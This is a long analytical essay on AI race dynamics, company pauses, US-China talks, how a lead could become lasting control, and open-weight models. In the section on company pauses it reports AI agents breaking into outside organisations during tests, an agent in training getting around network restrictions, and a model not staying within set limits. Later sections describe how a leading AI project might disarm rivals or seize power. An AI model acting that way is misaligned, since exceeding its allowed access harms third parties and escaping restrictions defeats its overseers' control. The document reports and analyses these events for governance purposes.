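In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose their precautions once, but real companies can speed up, stop and watch their rivals. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two such companies would slow down without a government telling them to, even if they cared only about profit.

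In their model, safety research advances at a steady speed. There is no danger while the more capable company's AI stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, a disaster can happen at any time, and the danger may grow the further the AI goes past it. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. Until then, each company earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

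Suppose profits would grow by 10% a year if both companies raced, and by 5% if both kept pace with safety research. If racing brought a constant risk of disaster, both would be better off pacing once that risk exceeded about 5% a year. A shared interest in pacing doesn't guarantee that it happens, however. Fudenberg and Koh find three cases:

- If the danger is low, both companies race.
- If it is intermediate, either pattern can last. Each company paces if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race.
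- If it is high, racing can't last, because the company in front would rather stop and wait for safety research or its rival to catch up.

The danger depends on the more capable of the two systems, so the leader can reduce it by holding back alone, while the follower cannot reduce it if the leader continues. The common argument that one company's restraint is pointless is therefore more convincing from the company in second place than from the one in first.

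Fudenberg and Koh also find that pacing becomes harder when companies can hide what they have built internally, because a company that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion, that more information about capabilities can increase the risk. With two teams, maximum enmity and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, their formulas give a 50% chance of disaster if neither team knows either capability and 67% if both teams know both.

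The disagreement comes from different assumptions about timing. Knowing that a rival is close gives teams a reason to cut precautions if they choose only once, but knowing about rivals makes cheating less profitable if teams can keep responding to each other. The second assumption is closer to how companies work, so the case for making them disclose their internal models seems stronger than the case for secrecy.

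A successful pause could reduce the risk of catastrophe without making power less concentrated. Two companies that slowed down together would still be the two leading companies, and rules that enforced the slower pace might keep newcomers out. Fudenberg and Koh note that critics have made this objection to government intervention.

### Whether winning is worth it

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that a state would be unwise to race to superintelligence even if it expected to win, because the assumptions behind the race also make it self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, a rival has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. Racing also leaves the leading country less time to make sure it can control the system, and an unbeatable weapon might let its own leaders become dictators.

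In *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that a race encourages secrecy and takes time and money from safety research. They also doubt that a lead would last, because spies could copy what the leader had built. They and Matthew Rendall develop the argument further in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), which warns that the United States might lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI.

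Rendall and colleagues describe how a war might start. Nobody can count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each side might think it would win. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips also comes from Taiwan, where tensions are already high. But they give reasons to doubt that a war would start. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it exists, and attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless would be extremely reckless. They think an attack would be more likely if a rival's systems were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

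People who favour racing answer the point about control with Aschenbrenner's idea that the leader could use part of a comfortable lead to work on safety. In the race model, the leader uses its whole lead, Δ, for precautions because it fears a disaster. A leader that thought the danger was small might skip the precautions and keep its lead. Rendall and colleagues raise a similar objection, as they see little sign that the Trump administration cares whether superintelligence would do what people want. They add that Aschenbrenner has to assume that China would not attack first, and that Washington could then persuade or force Beijing to accept its safety rules.

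Another reply is that restraint can't work, whatever its merits, because the incentives are too strong. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, describes AI development as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, much as Basu does. He considers coordination harder than it was for nuclear weapons, partly because nobody can separate military from civilian AI or easily check what a rival is doing. He cites as evidence the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years.

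That comparison is weak, because countries already at war have little reason to hold back. The claim about incentives also fails in Fudenberg and Koh's model when a disaster would ruin the leader too. Dasdan wrote in a December 2025 working paper that voluntary pauses "fail to materialize", but several took place the following summer.

### Whether China and the United States are racing

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance, disputes the argument's premise that China is racing the United States to superintelligence. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026), he concludes that American actors have created and promoted almost all of that story. Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They point out that China hasn't publicly behaved as if it were trying to get there first, and that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded nuclear weapons. The United States also allowed sales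 of H200 chips to China, which would be strange in an arms race. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in exaggerating the threat.

If expectations decide whether rivals race, as in the intermediate case of Fudenberg and Koh's model, talk of a race can help start one. Politicians and executives could then also weaken the race by describing it differently, which fits the distribution thesis better than the competition thesis.

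Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument has limits. Public statements are poor evidence of what a secretive government plans, and the American restrictions of November 2026 on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies look more like racing than the H200 sales did. The argument also concerns states, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers and researchers whatever the Chinese government intends.

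### A deal that assumes the other side will cheat

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters around Daniel Kokotajlo, published the most detailed proposal for restraint between the two countries. The proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes year by year what might happen if the United States made only good decisions. *Introducing Plan A*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, summarises it. Alexander contributed some of the plan's text.

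In the plan, an American president decides that the situation is out of control and proposes joint regulation to China. The forecasters think China might accept because it shares some of the same fears and because an enforced tie is better than losing. Neither government trusts the other, so the deal has to work even if both try to cheat:

- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make.
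- They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for large data centres. The forecasters estimate that this would find 98.5% of them.
- They move the chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors can monitor what the other is doing. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to get ready.

The forecasters estimate that a government that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion with it. Under the plan, the deal is therefore meant to gain a decade or two. Alexander gives two more reasons not to wait longer. Arms treaties tend to collapse, as New START did when Russia and the United States let it expire in 2026. Training also gets cheaper, and once someone can build a dangerous system with a university laboratory's equipment, inspectors won't be able to find every project.

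The plan is a serious answer to the claim that nobody could verify a slowdown, though the estimates come from the people proposing it. It includes much less about how to get a government that wants such a deal, because it assumes one. It would also put almost all of the world's AI chips under the supervision of two governments, which might prevent either from dominating the other but would give people elsewhere little say.

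### What the companies did

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that under the revised policy, the company would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. This is the year's clearest evidence for the competition thesis, because a company that had promised to hold back on its own decided it could do so only with a lead, much like the leader in the race model. The condition also suggests a remedy, since a rule that slowed every competitor would remove the reason for refusing to pause.

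Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work within the next eight months:

- In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped part of its training for two weeks and postponed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026).
- At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests. A month later, in *Improving Our Alignment and Security Efforts* (2026), it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.
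- On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in training got around network restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and then paused other training and testing of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, the Press Trust of India (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites.
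- OpenAI also shelved the public release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits OpenAI set for it, according to Reuters.

The companies made all these decisions after finding problems in their own systems, and none depended on a promise that a rival would pause too. Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, the same week OpenAI was stopping its training.

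The pauses count against the strongest version of the competition thesis, that a company can never risk stopping, because OpenAI sacrificed a planned release while its rivals carried on. They count less against a moderate version. A two-week pause uses up only part of a lead of a few months, and a company whose agents have broken into other people's computers has lawsuits and investigations to worry about. Self-interest may fully explain the pauses, as it explains restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The pauses also didn't change who owned or controlled the models, so we can learn little from them about distribution.

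Leaders of AI companies tried to coordinate in September. On the 12th, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. In January he had called stopping or substantially slowing the technology untenable. He may still think it untenable for one company to stop alone, since he committed Anthropic only to the evaluators. Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too. Fudenberg and Koh report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk also voiced support.

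Altman's promise is a small example of one company matching another's caution, the reverse of what the laboratory players often did. But evaluators don't slow a company down unless somebody acts on their findings. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, that asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which would make it possible to slow down later. Signing the letter didn't commit anyone to slow down now.

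By November the field as a whole did not seem to have slowed. In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, as recounted in the newsletter thezvi, Paul Christiano said he thought data from Anthropic and the testing organisation METR were consistent with AI progress having roughly doubled in speed over the previous six to twelve months. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency. He saw about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nothing slowed progress.

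In a series of public lectures that month, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He admitted that no quantitative model supports such a number. He thinks companies should probably slow down now while they improve their security. A company that first builds a dangerous system and then pauses may find that someone has stolen it, leaving the company in a close race with a less careful rival. This weakens a common argument for racing, because if a lead is easy to steal, hurrying to get one protects a country less than it expects.

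### What the two governments did

President Trump rejected the calls for a slower pace. In September he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the reason the competition thesis would give, but the decision was still his, and he made it when the heads of several leading American developers were saying they would welcome a slower pace. The US government can restrict chip sales around the world, so it could at least have offered to coordinate a slowdown.

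Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the American text calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese text calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the agreement doesn't single out systems that surpass people.

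Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to warn each other of serious incidents, while they continued to compete for supremacy. The dialogue is meant to prevent misunderstandings, which would help reduce the danger of accidental war that Rendall and colleagues describe. It doesn't limit how fast either country develops AI.

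Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI and not to let AI take major military action by itself. Chinese state media gave a more general account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi called for cooperation against safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control.

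If Bessent's version is accurate, the promise concerns who controls weapons, which according to the distribution thesis is one of the things governments can decide during a race. It could also limit what a few leaders can do with an automated army, if the people involved are free to refuse. But so far it is only a spoken understanding, and neither country has explained how the other could check it.

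The race continued alongside the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department announced its restrictions on remote access to advanced chips, and China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026), analysts said the restrictions would test the improved relationship. The two leaders expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

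These talks show that rivals can cooperate when an accident would hurt both. They are weak evidence about whether rivals can give up an advantage, because the agreements don't require either side to do so. Whether China would accept a slower pace will remain guesswork until an American government offers one.

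## Whether a lead in AI turns into lasting control

If rivals catch up with the leading AI company or country within weeks, a race could make several of them powerful without putting any one in charge. But if the leader can disable its rivals before they catch up, it can decide how power is distributed from then on, and rules written later will make no difference. So the competition thesis is strongest if even a short lead can become permanent, while the distribution thesis depends on people having enough time to write and enforce rules before that happens.

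### How far ahead the leaders are

Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra list scores of 125.8 for OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023), 142.3 for o1 (December 2024), 150 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 167 for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026). The best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year.

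OpenAI built all four of those models, but its competitors have stayed close enough that Cotra called ChatGPT and Claude "fairly interchangeable" in June 2026. The lead can also change quickly. On 7 September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were tied at 53 on an index that the company Artificial Analysis uses to compare models. By the end of the month, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58.

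At 15 points a year, a three-month lead equals 3.75 points on Epoch's index, about half the gap between o1 and GPT-5. A lead of that size may win customers, but it seems unlikely to give anyone control of a country. Public rankings can miss a larger lead, though, because they mostly cover models that outsiders can use. OpenAI was testing GPT-6.1 Astra internally when it shelved the release, and a company that stopped releasing its best models could get much further ahead before anyone else noticed.

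### How a few months could become a large gap

Cotra argues that a lead of a given length would matter much more in an intelligence explosion, because AI would enormously accelerate AI research and the leading company would get more done each month. A company a few months ahead when AI catches up with human researchers could soon have a system vastly more powerful than any competitor's.

Epoch's index gives a rough idea of the size of the effect:

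1. The leader starts three months ahead, which is 3.75 points at today's pace.
2. Its AI becomes good enough at research to make its progress ten times as fast, or 150 points a year. The follower continues at 15.
3. After three months, the follower reaches the level at which the leader sped up. The leader has gained 37.5 points in the meantime.

The table repeats the calculation for smaller accelerations and compares the results with past progress.

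| Leader's progress | What a three-month lead is worth | Past step of similar size |
|---|---|---|
| Normal speed | 3.75 points | Half the step from o1 to GPT-5 |
| 2 times as fast | 7.5 points | o1 to GPT-5 |
| 6.5 times as fast | 24 points | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
| 10 times as fast | 37.5 points | Slightly less than GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra |

Once the follower's research also runs ten times faster, both companies gain 150 points a year and stay 37.5 points apart, with the follower still three months behind. A tenfold acceleration therefore doesn't make a lead last any longer, but it gives the leader three months in which to do something that its rivals can't undo.

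The gap would close within three months if the leader ran short of chips and stalled. It would keep growing for as long as each improvement in AI sped up research further. Index points may not mean much at these levels, since nobody knows what a model 37 points above GPT-6 Astra could do.

The calculation also assumes that the follower gets no help from the leader's AI. In practice, the follower might steal the model, hire people who worked on it, or pay to use it. Suppose it could rent enough of the leader's AI to make its own research five times as fast. It would then reach the level at which the leader sped up in about 18 days instead of three months, and the gap at that point would be 7.5 points instead of 37.5. The rivalry between the companies is the same in both cases, so this is a fairly direct example of what the distribution thesis predicts. But the follower could rent the AI only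 if the leader had to sell to its competitors, because the leader would have strong reasons to refuse.

### Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Even so, such a steep rise in six months suggests that the automation Cotra has in mind is under way in at least one company.

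Automating a quarter of the work doesn't make research a quarter faster, let alone ten times faster. If the steps of a project have to happen one after another and AI does some of them in no time at all, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − share of the time that AI saves).

Saving 26% of the time makes research about 1.35 times as fast. Saving half doubles the speed, and making it ten times as fast requires saving 90%. AI could speed up research more than this if it also found ideas that people would have missed, but the formula helps explain why Claude could take over a lot of work at Anthropic without progress becoming dramatically faster.

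Epoch's index shows no such change so far. The best score rose 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, or about 16 points a year, which is close to the earlier trend. This is hard to reconcile with Paul Christiano's reading of data from Anthropic and METR, which is that progress may have roughly doubled in speed. The index may be too coarse to show the acceleration, or the acceleration may be too recent, since much of the work on GPT-6 Astra must have taken place before the summer. In the November lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano expects much faster gains within a year or two, as AI starts to automate AI research the way it has already automated mathematics.

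Mathematics may be a poor guide to how fast AI can improve itself, because a proof needs little except thought, while AI research also needs experiments on scarce chips. Scott Alexander calls the speed of self-improvement one of the biggest blank spots in his understanding of AI. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, he writes that nobody knows whether progress would fizzle out for lack of chips or "go vertical" when there is far more research talent than compute.

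A recent change in how models use compute makes chips matter even more. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (2026), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies rapid AI progress, James Tillman explains that early reasoning models improved with more compute on a task only up to roughly the amount they had used per task in training. Some newer models seem to keep improving far beyond that amount, at least in areas such as mathematics and hacking, where progress is easy to check. Before, a company that wanted to use an enormous amount of compute to find a better training algorithm would have had to train its model on many tasks of the same size. Now it may be able to train on small tasks and use that much compute only on the search for the algorithm.

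Tillman expects this to make the most impressive capabilities advance faster and to change how AI companies race. Having the most chips would likely matter more relative to having the best model, since a company with a slightly weaker model could run it for much longer on the problem that mattered. Outsiders would also find it harder to know who was ahead, because a safety tester who spends a thousand dollars on a task learns little about what the same model can do with ten million.

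### What a leader could do with three months

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note that its author calls work in progress, also describes how a temporary lead might become permanent. Whoever builds the first AGI has to decide whom it obeys, and the obvious choice is the project's own board. If AGI then quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and sabotage competing projects. It would then have become something like a world government without intending to. It could still give power back, for example by publishing its models, but nobody could force it to do so.

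How likely a lead in AI is to turn into lasting control depends on how fast AI improves, how long the improvement continues, and how much the leading project needs anyone outside it. The third condition gets too little attention. A project that still had to buy chips from Taiwan, electricity from a local utility and drones from a contractor would depend on suppliers who could refuse to sell.

Putting a new capability to use also takes time. Alexander estimates an even chance that at least ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of office jobs and AI that actually does half of them. On that schedule, a three-month lead would end long before the leader had automated the economy. The delay matters less for things that software can do alone. An AI that finds security flaws can be used without thousands of companies reorganising their offices, so a short lead is probably more dangerous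 in cyberwarfare than in manufacturing.

In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, August 2025), Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, examines whether a lead in AI could become permanent through economic growth. Countries growing at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes, but AGI might end that pattern if one country got it first and grew much faster than the others.

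If a country with a quarter of world output, a share that none exceeds today, grew by 30% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce half of world output after a little under five years and 90% after about 14. But if the others matched its growth rate after two years, its share would stop at about 35%, and if they matched it after three months, at 26%. Even with growth far beyond anything in history, a lead of a few months would hardly change a country's share of world output.

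The result would be different if larger economies also grew faster, perhaps because they could run more AI researchers and build more robots. The biggest economy would then keep extending its lead even after every other country had the same technology. It might also attract most of the world's investment, which Trammell and Patel expect to move very easily between countries once factories don't need workers.

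A leader could also try to block its rivals instead of outgrowing them. In a November 2026 podcast from Forethought, Davidson and Avi Parrack, a former researcher there, discussed whether the United States could do this in space. Once its Starship rocket flies regularly, SpaceX could give the country about 99% of the world's launch capacity. The United States might then fill the best orbits, station missile interceptors there and stop other countries from following. Rivals could respond by jamming or hacking satellites, blinding them with lasers or attacking launch sites. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

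That forecast separates having the means to dominate from deciding to use them. Competition may explain why a country acquires the means, but it explains much less of what the country's leaders do with them, which depends on what they want and on who at home can stop them.

### Two ways to restrain the leading company

Cotra worries mainly about the leading AI company. Like Amodei, she thinks people will need AI to defend themselves against AI. If one company's system is far better than everyone else's, only that system can provide the defence. The police and the army would then depend on a single supplier, whose AI might be loyal to the company's chief executive. Or the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened even the US military.

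It might seem best to make sure that several companies always have equally capable AI. Cotra considers this and sees two problems. Companies in a tighter race have less time to make sure they can control what they build, so protection against one company's power could increase the danger of losing control to AI. It would also be difficult to engineer such a tie precisely. She prefers two other measures:

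- A company would have to let anyone buy access to any model that it uses internally.
- Companies would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that made it hard for the chief executive or anyone else to secretly train them otherwise.

Somebody independent would have to verify that companies complied with either rule.

The sales rule would reduce the gap, as the earlier calculation suggests, because competitors could use the leader's AI for their own research. But it would also put powerful hacking tools on sale as soon as the developer started using them. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners so that they could repair software first, and the sales rule would have prohibited this unless it allowed exceptions for dangerous models. Those exceptions would give a company that wanted to keep its advantage a reason to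 call its best models dangerous. The rule would also do little for anyone who couldn't afford enough access to compete.

Training models to obey the law leaves the company's lead intact but limits what the company can do with it. This seems the more promising of Cotra's ideas, because it doesn't require anyone to slow down or release something dangerous. It works less well against a government, which can change the law or claim that its orders are legal. Linch, a commenter on Cotra's essay, thinks the government is much more likely to take over AI companies, partly or fully, than a company is to overpower the state. The executive branch might then decide what the models were trained to obey.

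### Why heads of government account for most of the risk

The November 2026 estimates by nonplus in Forethought's newsletter support Linch's concern. They put the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at 23%, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and obeys its controllers. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance of both happening would get about 11.5% from these routes. The 23% figure also excludes worlds in which AI itself or a ruling elite of several hundred people takes over.

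The two routes that contribute most are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI and the head of a democratic government teaming up with a leading AI company. Company leaders account for only about 8%.

*AGI and World Government* explains why a company is less likely than a state to end up in charge. A government starts with far more military and police power than any company, and it can monitor a company, take it over or threaten to do so. No comparable authority stands above a government, though other countries could threaten it with war, or refuse to sell it essential parts for making chips, unless it shared its models. At home, courts, legislators, officials and soldiers can restrain a head of government, but automation could weaken those checks.

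An autocracy that overtook the democracies in AI would have won a race, which fits the competition thesis. Rules that spread power inside the United States would not prevent this, and might make it more likely if they slowed American developers. But so few people would be in charge afterwards because the winner was already an autocracy. A democracy that won the same race could leave power with its voters, if its institutions survived.

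The alliance between a president and an AI company depends much more on those institutions. Rivalry with China might create the opportunity, since a president can say that winning requires merging the best laboratory with the army. Whether the alliance succeeds depends on who else has access to the models, whether judges can stop their misuse, and whose instructions the models follow. The distribution thesis is about these questions.

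A policy that makes one of these routes less likely can make the other more likely. Putting American chips and researchers under a single government project might keep an autocracy from getting ahead, but it would also give a president nearly everything needed to dominate the country. People who argue for national leadership in AI usually consider only the danger from abroad.

In *AGI and World Government*, Forethought proposes that a coalition of democracies run the project, so that the other members can resist if one government turns authoritarian. It argues for leaving out the rest of the world at first because moving from one ruler to a hundred million people with a say multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while going from there to all eight billion multiplies it only by another 80. Forethought accepts that the excluded countries would need large benefits and credible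 guarantees of their sovereignty, partly because a country that expects someone else to rule it may steal the models or attack the project. The coalition would have fixed votes and would expire after a set period, when its members would have to negotiate a permanent arrangement.

Dario Amodei has moved in a similar direction. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Obsolete, 2026) reports that when a CBS interviewer asked him in September whether he would give up Anthropic's technology to the government, he said he would consider some kind of joint oversight by "the right combination of governments". He thinks a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. The article objects that a truly democratic process would start by asking people whether they wanted the technology at all, which Amodei and others have already decided for them.

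Amodei also said that joint governance would take years to build. If a three-month lead can become permanent, governments would have to set up such a coalition before anyone knew who would win. That timing might even make the coalition easier to form, since a government that could still lose has more reason to share control than one that has just won.

### How far to trust the probabilities

The most systematic survey of expert opinion is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked 272 experts in late 2025 to rate 24 risks from AI over the next five years. It was a Delphi study, in which the experts answered anonymously over three rounds and could revise their ratings after reading one another's reasons.

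The experts rated competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, at an average severity of 3.49 on a scale from 1 to 5, tied with dangerous capabilities for the highest rating. They gave a 16.6% chance that such a race would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as usual. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy. Centralisation of power was also among the five most severe risks.

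The experts then rated the same risks on the assumption that organisations and governments took practical countermeasures. Their estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 10% or less, while their estimate for the centralisation of power stayed above 10%. This is better evidence that the experts consider concentrated power hard to reduce than of what they think causes it. The result could be read as evidence against both theses. If racing caused most of the concentration, measures that reduced racing should have lowered both risks by similar amounts, and if governments could easily spread power, the experts should have expected countermeasures to do more about it. But the survey defined competitive dynamics by the danger of unsafe products, and its countermeasures weren't designed to test what happens when a society shares access or control widely.

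Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as a summary of what experts believe, not as measured frequencies. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should use numbers like these at all. They argued this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay they republished in 2026 because they think such estimates are no more rigorous now. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can use physics to calculate the danger from an asteroid. Forecasters of human extinction from AI have no similar past cases and no reliable theory. Putting a percentage on their intuition makes it look like the result of a method. Narayanan and Kapoor think this matters because governments owe an explanation to the people a policy burdens, and a guess doesn't provide one.

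That criticism was about extinction, but much of it also applies to the 23%, because even the inputs to the model behind that figure are gut feelings. *We're all going to die?* (2026), by a political scientist, takes the milder view that people can put a number on such a danger as long as everyone understands that it expresses personal confidence and doesn't work like the odds in a lottery.

Power concentration is also easier to study than extinction, because history includes many coups, elected leaders who dismantled their courts, and governments that took over companies. None of these cases involved superintelligence, so we can't use them to determine whether the right figure is 23%, 5% or 50%. They do give some support to the claim that a head of government is more dangerous than a company leader. That claim depends on who commands the police and the army, and anyone can check it without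 trusting a forecast.

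## Whether wider access to models spreads power

Publishing a model's weights is the simplest way to share it. Mark Zuckerberg and the companies behind July's open letter expect open models to keep AI from ending up in a few hands. But a copy of the weights is only a file. To get power from it, a person or organisation also needs:

- Compute. Someone has to own or rent enough chips to run the model.
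- Skill. Someone has to install the model, adapt it to the job and notice when it goes wrong.
- Data. A general model is much more useful to a hospital that can connect it to patient records, or to a bank that can connect it to transactions.
- Customers, or other people who act on the results. An excellent model that nobody uses doesn't influence anything.
- Freedom from the original developer. A user who still depends on the developer's permission or servers can lose both.

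Someone who downloads an open model may gain very little if they lack another resource needed to use it, such as computing power. Whoever supplies the scarcest of these resources can also charge a lot for it, so open models might shift power from developers to the owners of data centres.

### How far open models are behind

To spread power, open models also have to be good enough to compete with closed ones. In *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, Nagle and Yue (2025) measured how long open models took to catch up, using a method inspired by Epoch AI's work. For each week, they took the best closed model's score on a test and counted the weeks until an open model equalled it. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, the average wait fell from 27 weeks in the first half of 2024 to 13 weeks in the first half of 2025. They found a similar trend on tests of coding and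 conversation.

The latest average may be too low because the data end in September 2025, so Nagle and Yue couldn't observe the full wait for any closed model that no open model had matched by then. An open model that matches a closed one on GPQA's science questions could also still be far behind at hacking, which requires a long series of steps on a system that may have defences.

How much a three-month lag matters depends on the user. A company that wants a model to sort its mail can use an older one, but a company defending itself against the newest hacking tools may not be able to wait. INET's *Neural Network Effects* reports that by October 2024, 14 companies had built models better than the original GPT-4, released 19 months earlier. A given level of ability therefore seems to spread fairly quickly. But INET also reports that developers had been increasing the compute in frontier models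 about fourfold a year, which makes it harder for new companies to reach the frontier.

### Why most of the money went to closed models

People who doubt that open models spread power often cite the finding that closed models account for about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue. Both figures come from Nagle and Yue's paper, which used data for May to September 2025 from OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to hundreds of models through one connection. They measured usage by counting the tokens (roughly, words) that each model processed, and estimated revenue by multiplying the tokens by the lowest listed price. In one week in September, Anthropic's models brought in about $2.7 million through OpenRouter, while those of DeepSeek, the most successful developer of open models, brought in $76,000.

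OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. The figures leave out subscriptions to chatbots such as ChatGPT and people who run open models on their own computers. Nagle and Yue think the true share of closed models may be even higher, because OpenRouter attracts customers who like to try alternatives. That is plausible for customers who pay per token, but nobody knows how much private use of open models is missing from the data.

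Price and measured quality don't explain the gap. Open models cost about a sixth as much as closed ones and scored about 90% as well on GPQA. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers could have saved about $25 billion in 2025 by replacing closed models with open ones that were both cheaper and better on the tests.

Their data can't show why customers didn't switch. Eastwood, in *AI open models have benefits. So why aren’t they more widely used?*, reports Nagle's explanation. Companies build their software around one model and would have to rebuild some of it to use another. They may also have legitimate worries about security, reliability and regulation, especially when the model comes from China. Nagle thinks other worries are mistaken, such as the belief that using an open model makes private data public. He is also chief economist of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software,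 so he has some interest in this conclusion. Customers may also have noticed weaknesses in open models that the tests don't measure, in which case the $25 billion figure is too high.

If the cost of switching is the main obstacle, publishing more models won't help much by itself. When OpenAI changed how outside software connected to GPT-3.5, hundreds of applications faced an expensive migration, according to Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026). INET recommends common technical standards that would let customers switch models easily. Governments could require such standards without making anyone publish a model.

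The investor Tomasz Tunguz found that by mid-2026, open models processed 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens he could classify as open or closed. The share may partly reflect developers experimenting, since usage jumps when a new model comes out. Open models also still earn much less per token. If their prices relative to closed models were the same as in 2025, 69% of the tokens would bring them only about 26% of the revenue. Even so, usage shifted a lot in less than a year, and the older figures no longer describe well what developers on OpenRouter do.

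### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from July 2026, shows that a company can build a large model and still lack the compute to serve everyone who wants to use it. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reported that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally did better than GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 but worse than Claude Fable 5. Three days after presenting the model, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers because it didn't have enough compute to serve them. It published the weights a week later.

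Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks American chip controls made this strategy more attractive. A company that can't buy enough chips can still reach customers if other companies run its model on their chips. Moonshot had also learned from its first model, which was closed and attracted little interest, according to the technology newsletter Interconnected. So competition gave Moonshot a reason to widen access, which proponents of the competition thesis tend to overlook.

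The weights take up 1.56 terabytes, far more than any single chip can hold in memory. Lambda, a company that rents out computing power, ran one copy on 16 Nvidia B200 chips in two connected servers. It handled 32 requests at once and wrote about nine tokens a second for each. At Moonshot's prices of $3 per million tokens read and $15 per million written, the same tokens would cost about $29 an hour, or $1.80 per chip. A company that paid more than that to rent each chip would spend less by buying the tokens from Moonshot.

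Lambda didn't design its test to find the cheapest arrangement, and a busier or larger system would probably cost less per token. Hyperstack, another computing provider, notes that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. But systems of that size favour large cloud companies over a university or small business that wants its own copy.

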